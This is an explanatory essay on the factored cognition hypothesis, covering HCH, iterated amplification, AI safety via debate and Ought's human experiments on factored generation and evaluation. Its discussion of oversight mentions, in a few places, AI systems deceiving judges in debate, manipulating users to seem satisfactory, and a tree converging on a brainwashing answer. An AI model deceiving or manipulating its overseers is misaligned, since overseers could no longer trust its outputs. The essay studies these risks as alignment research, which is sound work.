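# The factored cognition hypothesis: can many short-lived agents with little context solve complex tasks?

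## What does the hypothesis claim, and why do iterated amplification and debate depend on it?

Factored cognition means doing a cognitive task by splitting it into small, mostly independent pieces, each handled by an agent, human or AI, that has little time and sees little of the whole task. The factored cognition hypothesis is that such agents can do essentially all important cognitive tasks this way, well enough to compete with other methods. The term comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought explained the idea in talks in spring 2018, and a transcript, *Factored Cognition* (2018), appeared on the AI Alignment Forum that December.

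Most of the interest in the hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People can train a system by judging its work only if they can tell good work from bad. Two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and debate, try to extend human supervision beyond that limit by breaking a hard question into parts that a person can handle. Both therefore rely, in somewhat different ways, on hard questions being divisible into such parts.

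### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you could look up facts, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations, but you could not say much about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if you had never studied the physics. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as capable and motivated as you are and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that you get each answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The step can be repeated by giving every copy 100 copies of its own, and so on, and the question is which tasks the whole hierarchy could and could not do.

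Each agent in the hierarchy works for at most 15 minutes, which is too little time to become a physicist. If the hierarchy can answer the physics question, the expertise must come from how the agents' work is combined.

Stuhlmüller's scheme replaces the imaginary copies with real people. Each person works briefly in a workspace, which contains one question and a scratchpad. They can reply to the question, write notes on the scratchpad, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different person, who has the same options. Each workspace also has a budget, which the person divides among the sub-questions so that the tree of workspaces can't grow without limit.

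The workspaces are isolated from one another, so the only context a person has is the question, the scratchpad and the answers to any sub-questions. Stuhlmüller suggested a limit of about 15 minutes per workspace. Someone who spends a week on a problem develops hunches and a sense of which approaches are hopeless, much of which they never write down. If a different person takes each workspace and soon leaves, this unwritten knowledge can't accumulate, and anything one step contributes to the next must be written in a question, a note or an answer. Stuhlmüller wanted this because machine learning can only imitate thinking that leaves a record.

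Multiplication is the easiest non-trivial case. Suppose the top question is 37 × 24.

- The person at the top asks for 37 × 20 and gets back 740.
- The same person asks for 37 × 4. Whoever receives this splits it again, into 30 × 4 = 120 and 7 × 4 = 28, and returns 148.
- The person at the top asks for 740 + 148, gets 888, and replies with that.

The worker who computes 7 × 4 does not need to know that the result is part of 37 × 24. The pieces are independent in what each worker must know, but they need not run at the same time. For example, the addition has to wait for the two products.

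Short plain-text messages would limit this arrangement because they cannot hold large objects. A question about why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car cannot include the novel, and a worker who writes a long essay cannot fit it into a short reply. Stuhlmüller's solution is the pointer, a reference to a large object that a worker can open in part or pass on unread. With pointers, many workspaces resemble steps in a computer program, because a worker can apply an instruction to each item on a list without knowing what the items are. The scheme can in principle run any algorithm, but whether short-lived workers can come up with the right one is a harder question.

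### The size of the tree

The labor involved is easy to miss in the thought experiment because the assistants answer instantly. Below is the total labor required if ordinary people fill the workspaces and each uses the full allowance of 100 sub-questions and 15 minutes.

| Levels of delegation | Workspaces | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 101 | about 25 |
| 2 | 10,101 | about 2,500 |
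| 3 | 1,010,101 | about 250,000 |

A quarter of a million hours on a single question is roughly 126 years of full-time work for one person, and a fourth level would multiply that by 100 again. Narrower trees also become unmanageable, but after more steps. If each worker consults just two others, the tree's size after *n* steps is on the order of 2ⁿ, which passes a billion at *n* = 30.

Automating individual steps is not enough either. Stuhlmüller pointed out that if the number of steps is exponentially large, a machine that handles 90% of them still leaves too many to carry out. The machine has to replace whole subtrees. Distillation does this by training one fast model to reproduce the answers of a slow group of agents.

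Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed alternating amplification and distillation, a method called iterated amplification, or IDA. The cycle starts with a tree of three, made up of one person and two human helpers. Developers train a model on the questions this group receives and the answers it gives. They then build another tree of three, but replace the two helpers with copies of the model, each of which has roughly the ability of the entire previous tree. After *n* rounds, the small tree stands in for one of size 2ⁿ that nobody had to run.

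Distillation explains why Stuhlmüller could accept decompositions that seem to require an absurd amount of work, such as listing every possible outcome to calculate a probability. But it is also a large assumption. He said in 2018 that rich domains would need much better machine learning than existed that May, and that some almost certainly could not be distilled efficiently even with it.

### Matching one person, and exceeding every other method

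Stuhlmüller asked whether factored cognition can "recover the ability of a single human working over time" on essentially all important tasks. He also asked whether, if it can, large enough trees can exceed the capability of any other systematic approach to solving problems.

A tree of workspaces might match a patient professional at ordinary work and then stop improving, however many workspaces were added, so showing that it can match a person would not show that it can exceed one. A clear failure to match one person would undermine both ambitions for the tasks concerned. Stuhlmüller suspected that this failure might occur on tasks where people learn concepts over a long period, such as solving a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook.

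To go beyond human ability, the tree also has to search for ways to split a problem, because a tree that relies on its workers' first ideas will be limited by them. Stuhlmüller proposed that a worker could ask "What approach should we take to this problem?", give that sub-question its own budget, and then ask for the result of carrying out the approach it returns. With more budget, the approach can change radically, and workers can also ask how best to look for approaches.

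In notes he later added to the post, Stuhlmüller clarified that factored cognition is a research question, not an approach to alignment on its own. The question is whether and how complex cognitive tasks can be split into relatively small, meaningful pieces. Even if they can, someone still needs to work out how to use this to train aligned systems. The answer would also interest people outside alignment who want to delegate mental work.

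He also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples. They split a problem in terms that the worker already understands, as when someone estimates an unknown quantity from rough bounds on its components. For problems far beyond the human overseer, the workers would in effect have to write general algorithms for learning and reasoning with concepts, which he thought harder to get right. The 37 × 24 example has the same limitation. It shows how decomposition works but doesn't test the hypothesis, because everyone learns at school how to split a product.

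### What iterated amplification needs

In the first paper on iterated amplification, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) observed that some tasks lack a reliable training signal. The rules of Go determine a game's score and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably score an economic policy or a plan for a city's transit system, because the true results take years to arrive. They proposed building a training signal for such tasks from the answers to easier questions.

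A human expert, H, receives a question, asks the model in training, X, a sub-question, reads the reply, repeats this a fixed number of times, and then writes an answer. The combined system is called Amplifyᴴ(X), and X is trained to predict its answers. At first X replies at random, so H effectively works alone and X learns to copy H's simple answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones X can handle, and X learns those answers next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this simplest version imitative amplification. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines replies.

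Iterated amplification assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of X, the model being trained, so that together they do better than one copy. The improvement in any single round can be small. If ten copies do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. In support, Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations, which often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and rivalries to manage. Copies of X don't have these problems, and they can run one after another. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because employees bring years of training to the job and remember last week's meeting, while a worker in a factored scheme has neither advantage. Distillation partly makes up for this, since a late version of X works only briefly on each question but carries in its parameters whatever it learned from earlier rounds.

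The proposal needs these gains to continue round after round, on every kind of question that matters and on the sub-questions those produce. If H and several copies of X eventually do no better than X alone on, for example, questions of scientific judgment, the training signal stops improving on those questions, and so does X. Developers who want safe systems to be competitive need any such plateau to be above what ordinary training achieves. In this setting, the factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that it will be.

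The paper illustrates a realistic split with a comparison of two transit designs. H asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The usefulness question divides into the needs of particular groups of riders, capacity at bottlenecks, and delays, and the cost question divides into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how to weigh present costs against distant ones, and X is supposed to learn these from H along with the facts. The outline is sensible, but the paper does not test it.

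The paper tests the training loop on five toy problems. In one, X sees a permutation σ of up to 64 items and must find where an item lands after *k* applications. The splitting rule is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), so a question about 16 applications becomes two questions about eight. X learned the five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of splitting, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, and Christiano and colleagues state that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

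Iterated amplification needs the hypothesis to hold for the process that produces the training answers, but not for the finished model, X. Training discards the tree, and X may learn to treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient.

The ideal behind that process is called HCH. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which first appeared elsewhere in 2016, imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another, and so on in an unlimited tree. Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". As one commenter noted, the tree does no work if each Hugh merely forwards his question unchanged, so HCH depends on Hugh passing down smaller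 questions than he received. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, wrote that whether HCH would be superintelligent with, say, an hour per person depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis.

A questioner asked Christiano what a limited version could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day each, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers had pointers, but added that most people are less optimistic. The questioner replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. In 2018, neither had experimental evidence for their view.

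### What debate needs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for two AI systems. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their example of counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes lie below 16. There are six, but Alice says seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second claim, because only 11 and 13 are prime in that half. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. She claims one in 12–13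 and one in 14–15, and Bob challenges 14–15. Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge checks that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins. For a range of a billion numbers, the same procedure takes about 30 rounds, and the judge still does only some addition and one primality test.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge who can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computing and inspects answers directly can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If the debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be far larger than NP. Iterated amplification has the same theoretical reach, since PSPACE also describes recursion to polynomial depth. Amplification builds up an answer from the whole tree, whereas a debate follows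 a single path down it, with the opponent choosing the branch. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since the theorem concerns ideal players and a judge who is an algorithm.

The analogy holds only if a dispute about a hard question can shrink as the dispute about primes did. Each smaller dispute must decide the larger one, until a judge with little context can settle the single point that remains. Arithmetic guarantees this because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong. Irving and colleagues imagine the same happening with a proof thousands of pages long, where the debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference that the judge can check without knowing what its terms mean. They expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they doubted whether debate can handle conclusions that rest on many lines of evidence at once. Focusing on one line works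 when the lines combine by something like addition, but it may fail when combining them takes judgment or concepts that nobody can formalise.

Debate requires less than basic iterated amplification in one respect, because the debaters may reach their answers by any means and splitting serves only to check an answer. The debaters also look for the weak point, so debate could work where no person would think of the right sub-question. An experiment on images of handwritten digits gave some early evidence that opposition helps. A classifier that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player chose the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false label in advance, the classifier picked the true label 88.9% of the time. However, the players could not lie about the pixels, and the experiment did not involve a chain of argument.

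Later theory has repaired part of the original result. The 2018 argument covered only deterministic AI systems and assumed that an honest debater could simulate them for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave protocols that also cover systems that behave randomly, and in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The most recent work on the proposal is *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. All of the protocols still need a person at the end. According to *Intuition*, an essay from a series on factored cognition, both schemes keep one step that does not decompose, which in HCH is solving a problem given the answers from below and in debate is judging the final statement.

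### Why alignment researchers wanted small steps

Splitting work this finely is inefficient, but it appealed to researchers as a way to supervise AI systems. Ordinary training rewards a system for its results and leaves the reasoning behind them unobserved. Stuhlmüller argued that alignment is a property of that reasoning, specifically of what the system is trying to do, so good results in training are not enough evidence of it. Christiano and colleagues also saw a problem with how results are measured. When nobody can judge the real goal, developers use a substitute such as user-reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises hard for satisfaction may learn to make things look better than they are or to manipulate its users.

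Dividing work into small steps could make it easier to supervise. Ought's progress update of December 2018 describes pieces of work that "individuals who don't know the big picture" can supervise. If people endorse every step, a bad outcome can arise only through a sequence of endorsed steps, which Stuhlmüller called far from a guarantee but a much better starting point. Ought's 2022 primer, *Factored Cognition*, expresses the same preference using a spectrum that runs from outcome-based systems, which are supervised by their final results, to process-based systems, which are built on task splits that people can understand and supervise step by step.

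Distillation complicates the argument. A reader of Stuhlmüller's post asked why anyone would break up a question that people can already answer if the model then trains only on the top question and the final answer. A few experts talking normally would produce the same data with much less effort. The objection seems right for questions people can already answer. The case for the tree is strongest on questions that no group of experts can answer this way. Even there, the distilled model copies the tree's answers rather than its reasoning, and Stuhlmüller's later notes call for separate checks that the copy is faithful, perhaps by inspecting the network's internals.

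The hypothesis concerns capability, so it could be true even if a large tree of individually sensible steps produced a result that none of its workers would approve of. Christiano thought that a cautious human makes the system weaker but probably better at serving that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have a system that was both powerful and good at serving their interests. A commenter suggested that HCH might settle on a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out a bad one. Stuhlmüller did not know whether the behaviour of a very large tree would depend chaotically on how its designers set it up, or whether all careful setups would produce much the same result.

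## What did Ought find when it tried this with people?

Between autumn 2018 and the end of 2019, Ought tested factored cognition on people. Volunteers and contractors played the short-lived agents because no AI system could yet do so. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Stuhlmüller said that Ought could have run the same experiments on language models if they had been available to it in 2017. The groups solved some problems and caught some false arguments, but they were slow and unreliable, and one person could usually finish the same tasks within an hour or two. Ought stopped before it had a setup in which failure would have been clear evidence against the hypothesis.

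### Ten minutes on someone else's program

Ben Goldhaber led Relay from September to November 2018. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then handed both to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. This continued until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

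In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They began 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. The 72-minute average doesn't show how long a relay needs to solve a problem, because it includes the 36 problems that players left unsolved.

Ought declined to compare the two directly because it had not run a rigorous trial of people working alone. It also noted that the players varied greatly in skill and that some could not have solved the problems in any format, so it is hard to blame a failure on the splitting. Most players were also new to the game and took several turns to learn to leave the next person in a better position instead of pushing the solution as far as they could. A practised team might do much better. The count of four also slightly understates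 how well the players did, because on one problem 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but one line of their code still contained a bug when the last player finished. Nobody could both understand the program and find the bug in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. That player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which needed no understanding of the full problem.

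That memory fits the hypothesis rather well, but Relay did not really test it. Unlike the workers in Stuhlmüller's tree, Relay players inherited everything their predecessors had written, could not delegate, and did not have to divide the problem. The bug shows how much a group loses when nobody stays long enough to know the code, but not what would have happened if separate people had written and tested each function.

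Ought tried the tree itself in the same months, using a web app called Mosaic that kept each participant inside a single workspace. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions, about one a week. In six of them, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, mostly with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few of the questions they attempted.

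Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". A twelvefold slowdown doesn't refute a hypothesis that allows for very large trees. The choice of task is a bigger problem, because one person could answer an SAT question without delegating anything in the roughly 15 minutes Stuhlmüller had suggested per workspace. The sessions showed that a tree can sometimes reproduce ten minutes of ordinary thought, but Ought doubted that the sessions had reached the hard part.

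Ought improved the method in two ways. It found that 90-second turns made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters could enter and leave a workspace. It also introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited time and full background knowledge. They directly answered any sub-question that seemed certain to be splittable, so the other participants could spend their time on those that might not be.

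### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought switched from studying factored generation to studying factored evaluation. In factored generation, participants split up the work of producing an answer, such as a list of the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, experts supply the answers and participants split up the work of judging them, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question about nouns.

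Ought argued that if experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding that ability out of small pieces, provided that someone can check the results. Checking is also often easier than producing, as with a Sudoku. Another reason to focus on evaluation came from the experiments, where any interesting task needed an enormous tree. Oracles could stand in for most of the tree, and an adversary could choose which branch to expand by looking for a failure of decomposition, but that setup is already close to factored evaluation. The last reason was that when a model in training can't copy a demonstration exactly, the demonstration alone doesn't determine which of two imperfect attempts is better. A judge who picks the better answer supplies that information.

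These are good reasons, but the change also narrowed what the experiments could show. Ought's evidence from March 2019 on bears mainly on debate and similar schemes, which split up only the work of checking an answer. The evidence on whether people with little context can together build up an answer to a hard question comes from Relay and a few hours of SAT questions.

The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible wrong one, and neither could lie about what the text said or where a quotation came from. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question also received an honest and a malicious answer, and a different judge chose between them by the same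 rules. This continued until a judge could choose without asking more questions.

In a talk in June 2019, Stuhlmüller showed the procedure on a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a frozen mixture of wood pulp and ice. Two experts were asked whether the plan could have worked. One answered that the approach had fundamental problems, the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who had never heard of the project couldn't choose between these answers, so the judge asked for the best argument on one side and learned that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat of pykrete. A later judge had to decide whether the presenters doubted that this would work at full scale. One expert quoted a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quoted one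 in which the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build a carrier. Even a judge who knew nothing else about the subject could easily choose between these two quotations.

Stuhlmüller hoped to have "relatively conclusive evidence" on limited sets of questions within about a year. Four months later, in its October 2019 progress update, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. Showing this would require judges to pick the honest answer consistently, including against a very strong malicious expert.

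Tree size was again an obstacle. One tree ran for more than two months, through 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and never produced a verdict on the top question. The rules made this likely, because each judge could ask six questions. If every judge used all six, a tree with three levels below the top would need 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judges to settle one question about a record review. Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Debate also saves work by exploring only one path.

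Ought had also expected people to develop good questioning strategies as they played, but they did not. Participants found tricks that worked for Pitchfork reviews and the particular rules, while Ought wanted methods that would also work for open-ended questions. Paul Christiano and William Saunders, who worked on Ought's experiments, proposed that a judge should always ask the experts what procedure to use for comparing the answers, and then follow it. Another idea was to have the experts present a complete argument in a standard format at the start and then check it piece by piece. Ought considered none of the strategies sufficient. It concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on them full time, and that tests should begin with very small trees.

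### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought's last human experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, followed that plan. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then made the best case for the claim using a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Without seeing the review, each judge estimated how likely one step was to hold. A step was either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims.

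Ought analysed 49 of these claim trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. They had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four people judged every step. Other participants judged the claim alone, or the claim with a few quotations but no subclaims, which brought the total to 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the judges were not relying on what they already knew about the films.

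Ought used a weakest-link rule to turn these estimates into a verdict. For each step, it took a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates. For example, if four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. If the percentile value for a step fell below a chosen threshold, the step failed, and a single failed step made the method classify the whole claim as false. This is sensible when every step in an argument is necessary. It also suited Ought because it cared more about avoiding false positives (accepting a false claim) than false negatives (rejecting a true one).

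The table gives the results for trees with subclaims. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
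| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the method accepted 11 claims, and ten of them were true. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, in order to get high precision, and settings that worked this well were rare. The first percentile is in practice the estimate of the most sceptical judge, so under the best rule one doubter at any step was enough to reject a claim. More moderate rules gave an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.59, while calling every claim false would have scored 0.51.

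The judgments separated true claims from false ones to some extent. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step, nine of the false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the true claims. The extra layer of subclaims helped less clearly. Accuracy was 0.69 with subclaims and 0.65 with quotations alone at the best settings, and Ought could not say whether the difference was significant. Judges who weighed subclaims had also seen somewhat more text. This comparison matters more for the factored cognition hypothesis than the headline figure does, because the hypothesis depends on larger trees doing better than smaller ones.

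Ought examined the nine false claims that judges accepted at a moderate setting to see why they got through. One, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats", so a judge who saw only these lines would reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and a reader of the whole review could tell, for instance because one of them is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters. The second expert could reply only with a quotation of about 200 characters, so a judge could reason correctly from the evidence shown and still be wrong.

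More careful judges would not have fixed that error, because the relevant context never reached them. Other errors came from steps that were still too complicated. In one tree, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China, and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the political statements were spreading. Judges missed that this did not follow from the subclaims. The reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the gap, because the review contains no line about an argument lacking evidence. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in the form of claims and splitting the steps further.

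Under the weakest-link rule, splitting a sound argument into more steps makes judges more likely to reject it. If judges pass each sound step 80% of the time, independently, a sound argument with four steps passes about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth five. If every claim above the bottom level has three subclaims, such a tree has 121 steps, and even judges who pass 99% of sound steps would approve a sound argument only about 30% of the time.

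Asking several people about each step helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority of seven judges who are each right 80% of the time is right about 97% of the time, which raises the chance of getting all four steps right from 41% to 87%, so Ought collected several judgments per step. However, the judges of the activist claim all saw the same misleading quotations, and a vote cannot correct a mistake they all had the same reason to make. Judges also tended to believe what they read, giving most claims, even false ones, more than 50% on average. They otherwise disagreed widely about the same step, which Ought took as a sign that the task was unclear to them.

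The method rejected 12 true claims at the moderate setting. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of these rejections, and six involved ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys the effect of the whole passage. Larger trees may help with such evidence, as Ought expected, but the experiment did not include any.

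The study's appendix lists other weaknesses. Ought's employees wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to pick claims that a small tree could support. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgments from people who said it had affected them. The instructions changed slightly during the study. These weaknesses make the study a trial run for a method, and Ought presented it as exploratory.

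### Why the human trials ended

Ought had listed improvements for a next round, but no next round appeared. The alignment writer Wei Dai commented on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a short post announcing the study, to ask whether this was the final update, what had happened, and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition, but nobody replied. The Ebert study is the last human experiment reported in Ought's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's announcements.

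When Ought introduced Elicit, which was at first a forecasting tool, it mentioned that it had finished the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, so they were over before the Ebert results came out. Ought had not yet decided to stop working with people, since in a February 2020 funding announcement it still described its work as small in scale and "mostly with human experts" (Ought, 2020).

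By October the emphasis had moved to automation. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argues that good reasoning can become abundant only if it is automated, because human work is too expensive. It still lists factored cognition and factored evaluation among the "yet unproven approaches" that might let machines exceed human performance. Ought planned for Elicit's users to do most of the thinking at first. Elicit would learn from the steps they took and gradually come to suggest whole decompositions for them to accept or reject. In 2019 Ought had already trained the language model GPT-2 to split factual questions into web searches, and about 30% of the final answers were correct. Elicit later became an assistant for scientific research and, in 2023, a separate company.

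Ought gave its fullest explanation in August 2022, when it answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone asked why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment, and Stuhlmüller replied by looking back at the early experiments. Choosing a task, whether essays, SAT questions or film reviews, had felt about as hard as choosing the mechanism to test. When an experiment failed, Ought often could not tell whether the mechanism did not work or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and Ought did not expect them to hold for systems that people would use. By building a product with real users, Ought would at least learn which tasks mattered.

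## Are there hard tasks that cannot be split in practice?

Part of the question that Ought's trials left open has a theoretical answer, because anything a computer can do breaks down into small steps. People still dispute whether agents who see only small pieces can find the right steps, and whether anyone can trust the resulting answer.

### Any computation can be split

In his 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller explained why his scheme can run any algorithm. The workspaces can act as an interpreter for a programming language, with each worker carrying out one small operation. So if the scheme fails on a problem, it is because workers with short tasks could not together come up with the necessary program.

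By December 2018, Ought had a small working example in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation using only functions. Software recorded how a person evaluated two short expressions. One of them, (λx.x)(λy.y), applies a function that returns its input unchanged to a copy of itself. The recorded steps were enough for the software to evaluate every later expression without further human help, including exponentiation and infinite loops. A few human decisions can therefore support unlimited computation, but the person making them must already know the language's rules.

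Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a similar result for language models. A model can call a fresh copy of itself on a sub-question, and the copy works in its own context and returns only its answer. Suppose the input has length *n* and each context has a size on the order of S(*n*), where S(*n*) is at least *n*. Recursive calls can then solve any problem that a computer can solve in 2^O(S(*n*)) steps, a number that grows exponentially with the context size. Without recursive calls, a model with the same context size is limited to roughly S(*n*)² steps.

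A simplified version of the argument treats a computer's memory as a row of cells. Each cell's content depends only on what that cell and its two neighbours contained a moment earlier. A copy finding the content of cell 5 at time 30 can therefore ask three other copies about cells 4, 5 and 6 at time 29, and they can do the same until the questions reach the original input. Each copy needs only the input, a time and a cell number. For a computation of a trillion steps, the time and cell number together take about 80 binary digits.

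The example also shows how much work splitting can require. A question about time 30 needs 30 levels of sub-questions, and one about the trillionth step needs a trillion. The copies also repeat each other's work. There are only 961 different questions between time 30 and time 0, but copies that don't share answers would make about 206 trillion calls at the lowest level alone. Storing answers for reuse removes most of this repetition, but the basic model in the theorem does not store them.

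Yang and colleagues show that if the number of levels has a fixed limit, such as two or three, recursion can in theory solve nothing that a single model couldn't solve by regularly summarising its work and continuing from the summary.

Recursion also does not shorten the material that has to be read. If the answer depends on one line of a long document, some copy needs that line in its context. The theorem proves that a split exists, but it does not provide a way for an agent to find it. The copies in the example follow an existing program, and Yang and colleagues trained the models in their experiments on the recorded steps of known search procedures, but nobody has a program like that for judging an economic policy.

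### Concepts that take weeks to learn

Someone who reaches the middle of the textbook in Stuhlmüller's example has solved many easier problems and has a feel for which methods tend to work. Workers with 15 minutes each would lack this experience and would have to replace it with something written down, but he was not sure how. One possible start was to translate the relevant chapters into explicit statements linked by pointers, so that later workers could ask whether one statement implies another.

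Stuhlmüller acknowledged that this resembles "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules, and that Ought was essentially trying to succeed where it had failed. He expected distillation to take care of the work of applying the rules, but somebody still has to find them. His example was judging whether two sentences contradict each other, which an English speaker can do at a glance for English sentences. A method that also works for languages none of the workers know would have to build up the meaning of each sentence from its phrases, and he thought finding that decomposition would be substantially harder than doing the original task.

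A better reply is that the workers need not be novices. In iterated amplification, a late version of the model could already know the first half of the textbook when it starts on the problem. The method might then work even if no group of short-lived people could solve such a problem from scratch. I find this plausible, but the concepts would then come from training, so the hypothesis would have to explain how the early trees produce answers good enough to teach the model those concepts.

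### Parts that affect one another

Experience in ordinary companies also suggests that some projects are hard to split because a problem in one part may be best solved by changing another. Suppose a team is building an instrument that contains a laser, custom electronics and software. The best fix for a problem with the laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with the electronics may disappear once someone realises that the customer needs something slightly different. Ten engineers can find these fixes because they keep explaining their work to each other until their knowledge overlaps. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would probably fail, since none of them would know enough to notice that the project was divided in the wrong place.

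Isolation makes workers more likely to repeat approaches that have already failed. An engineer who stays on a project can speak up when a colleague suggests something that failed last week. In Stuhlmüller's tree, the worker who saw it fail has already replied and left, and the next worker has no reason to ask whether it has been tried.

Companies with hundreds of employees regularly do what no individual could, and assembly lines and competitive markets divide production very well, so some sceptics go too far when they conclude that people are bad at splitting intellectual work in general. But these successes don't establish the hypothesis, because an employee may spend years on one large part of a project, while the hypothesis is about short-lived agents with little context. The standard for alignment is also demanding, because one essential sub-problem that the workers cannot split may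 spoil the whole answer.

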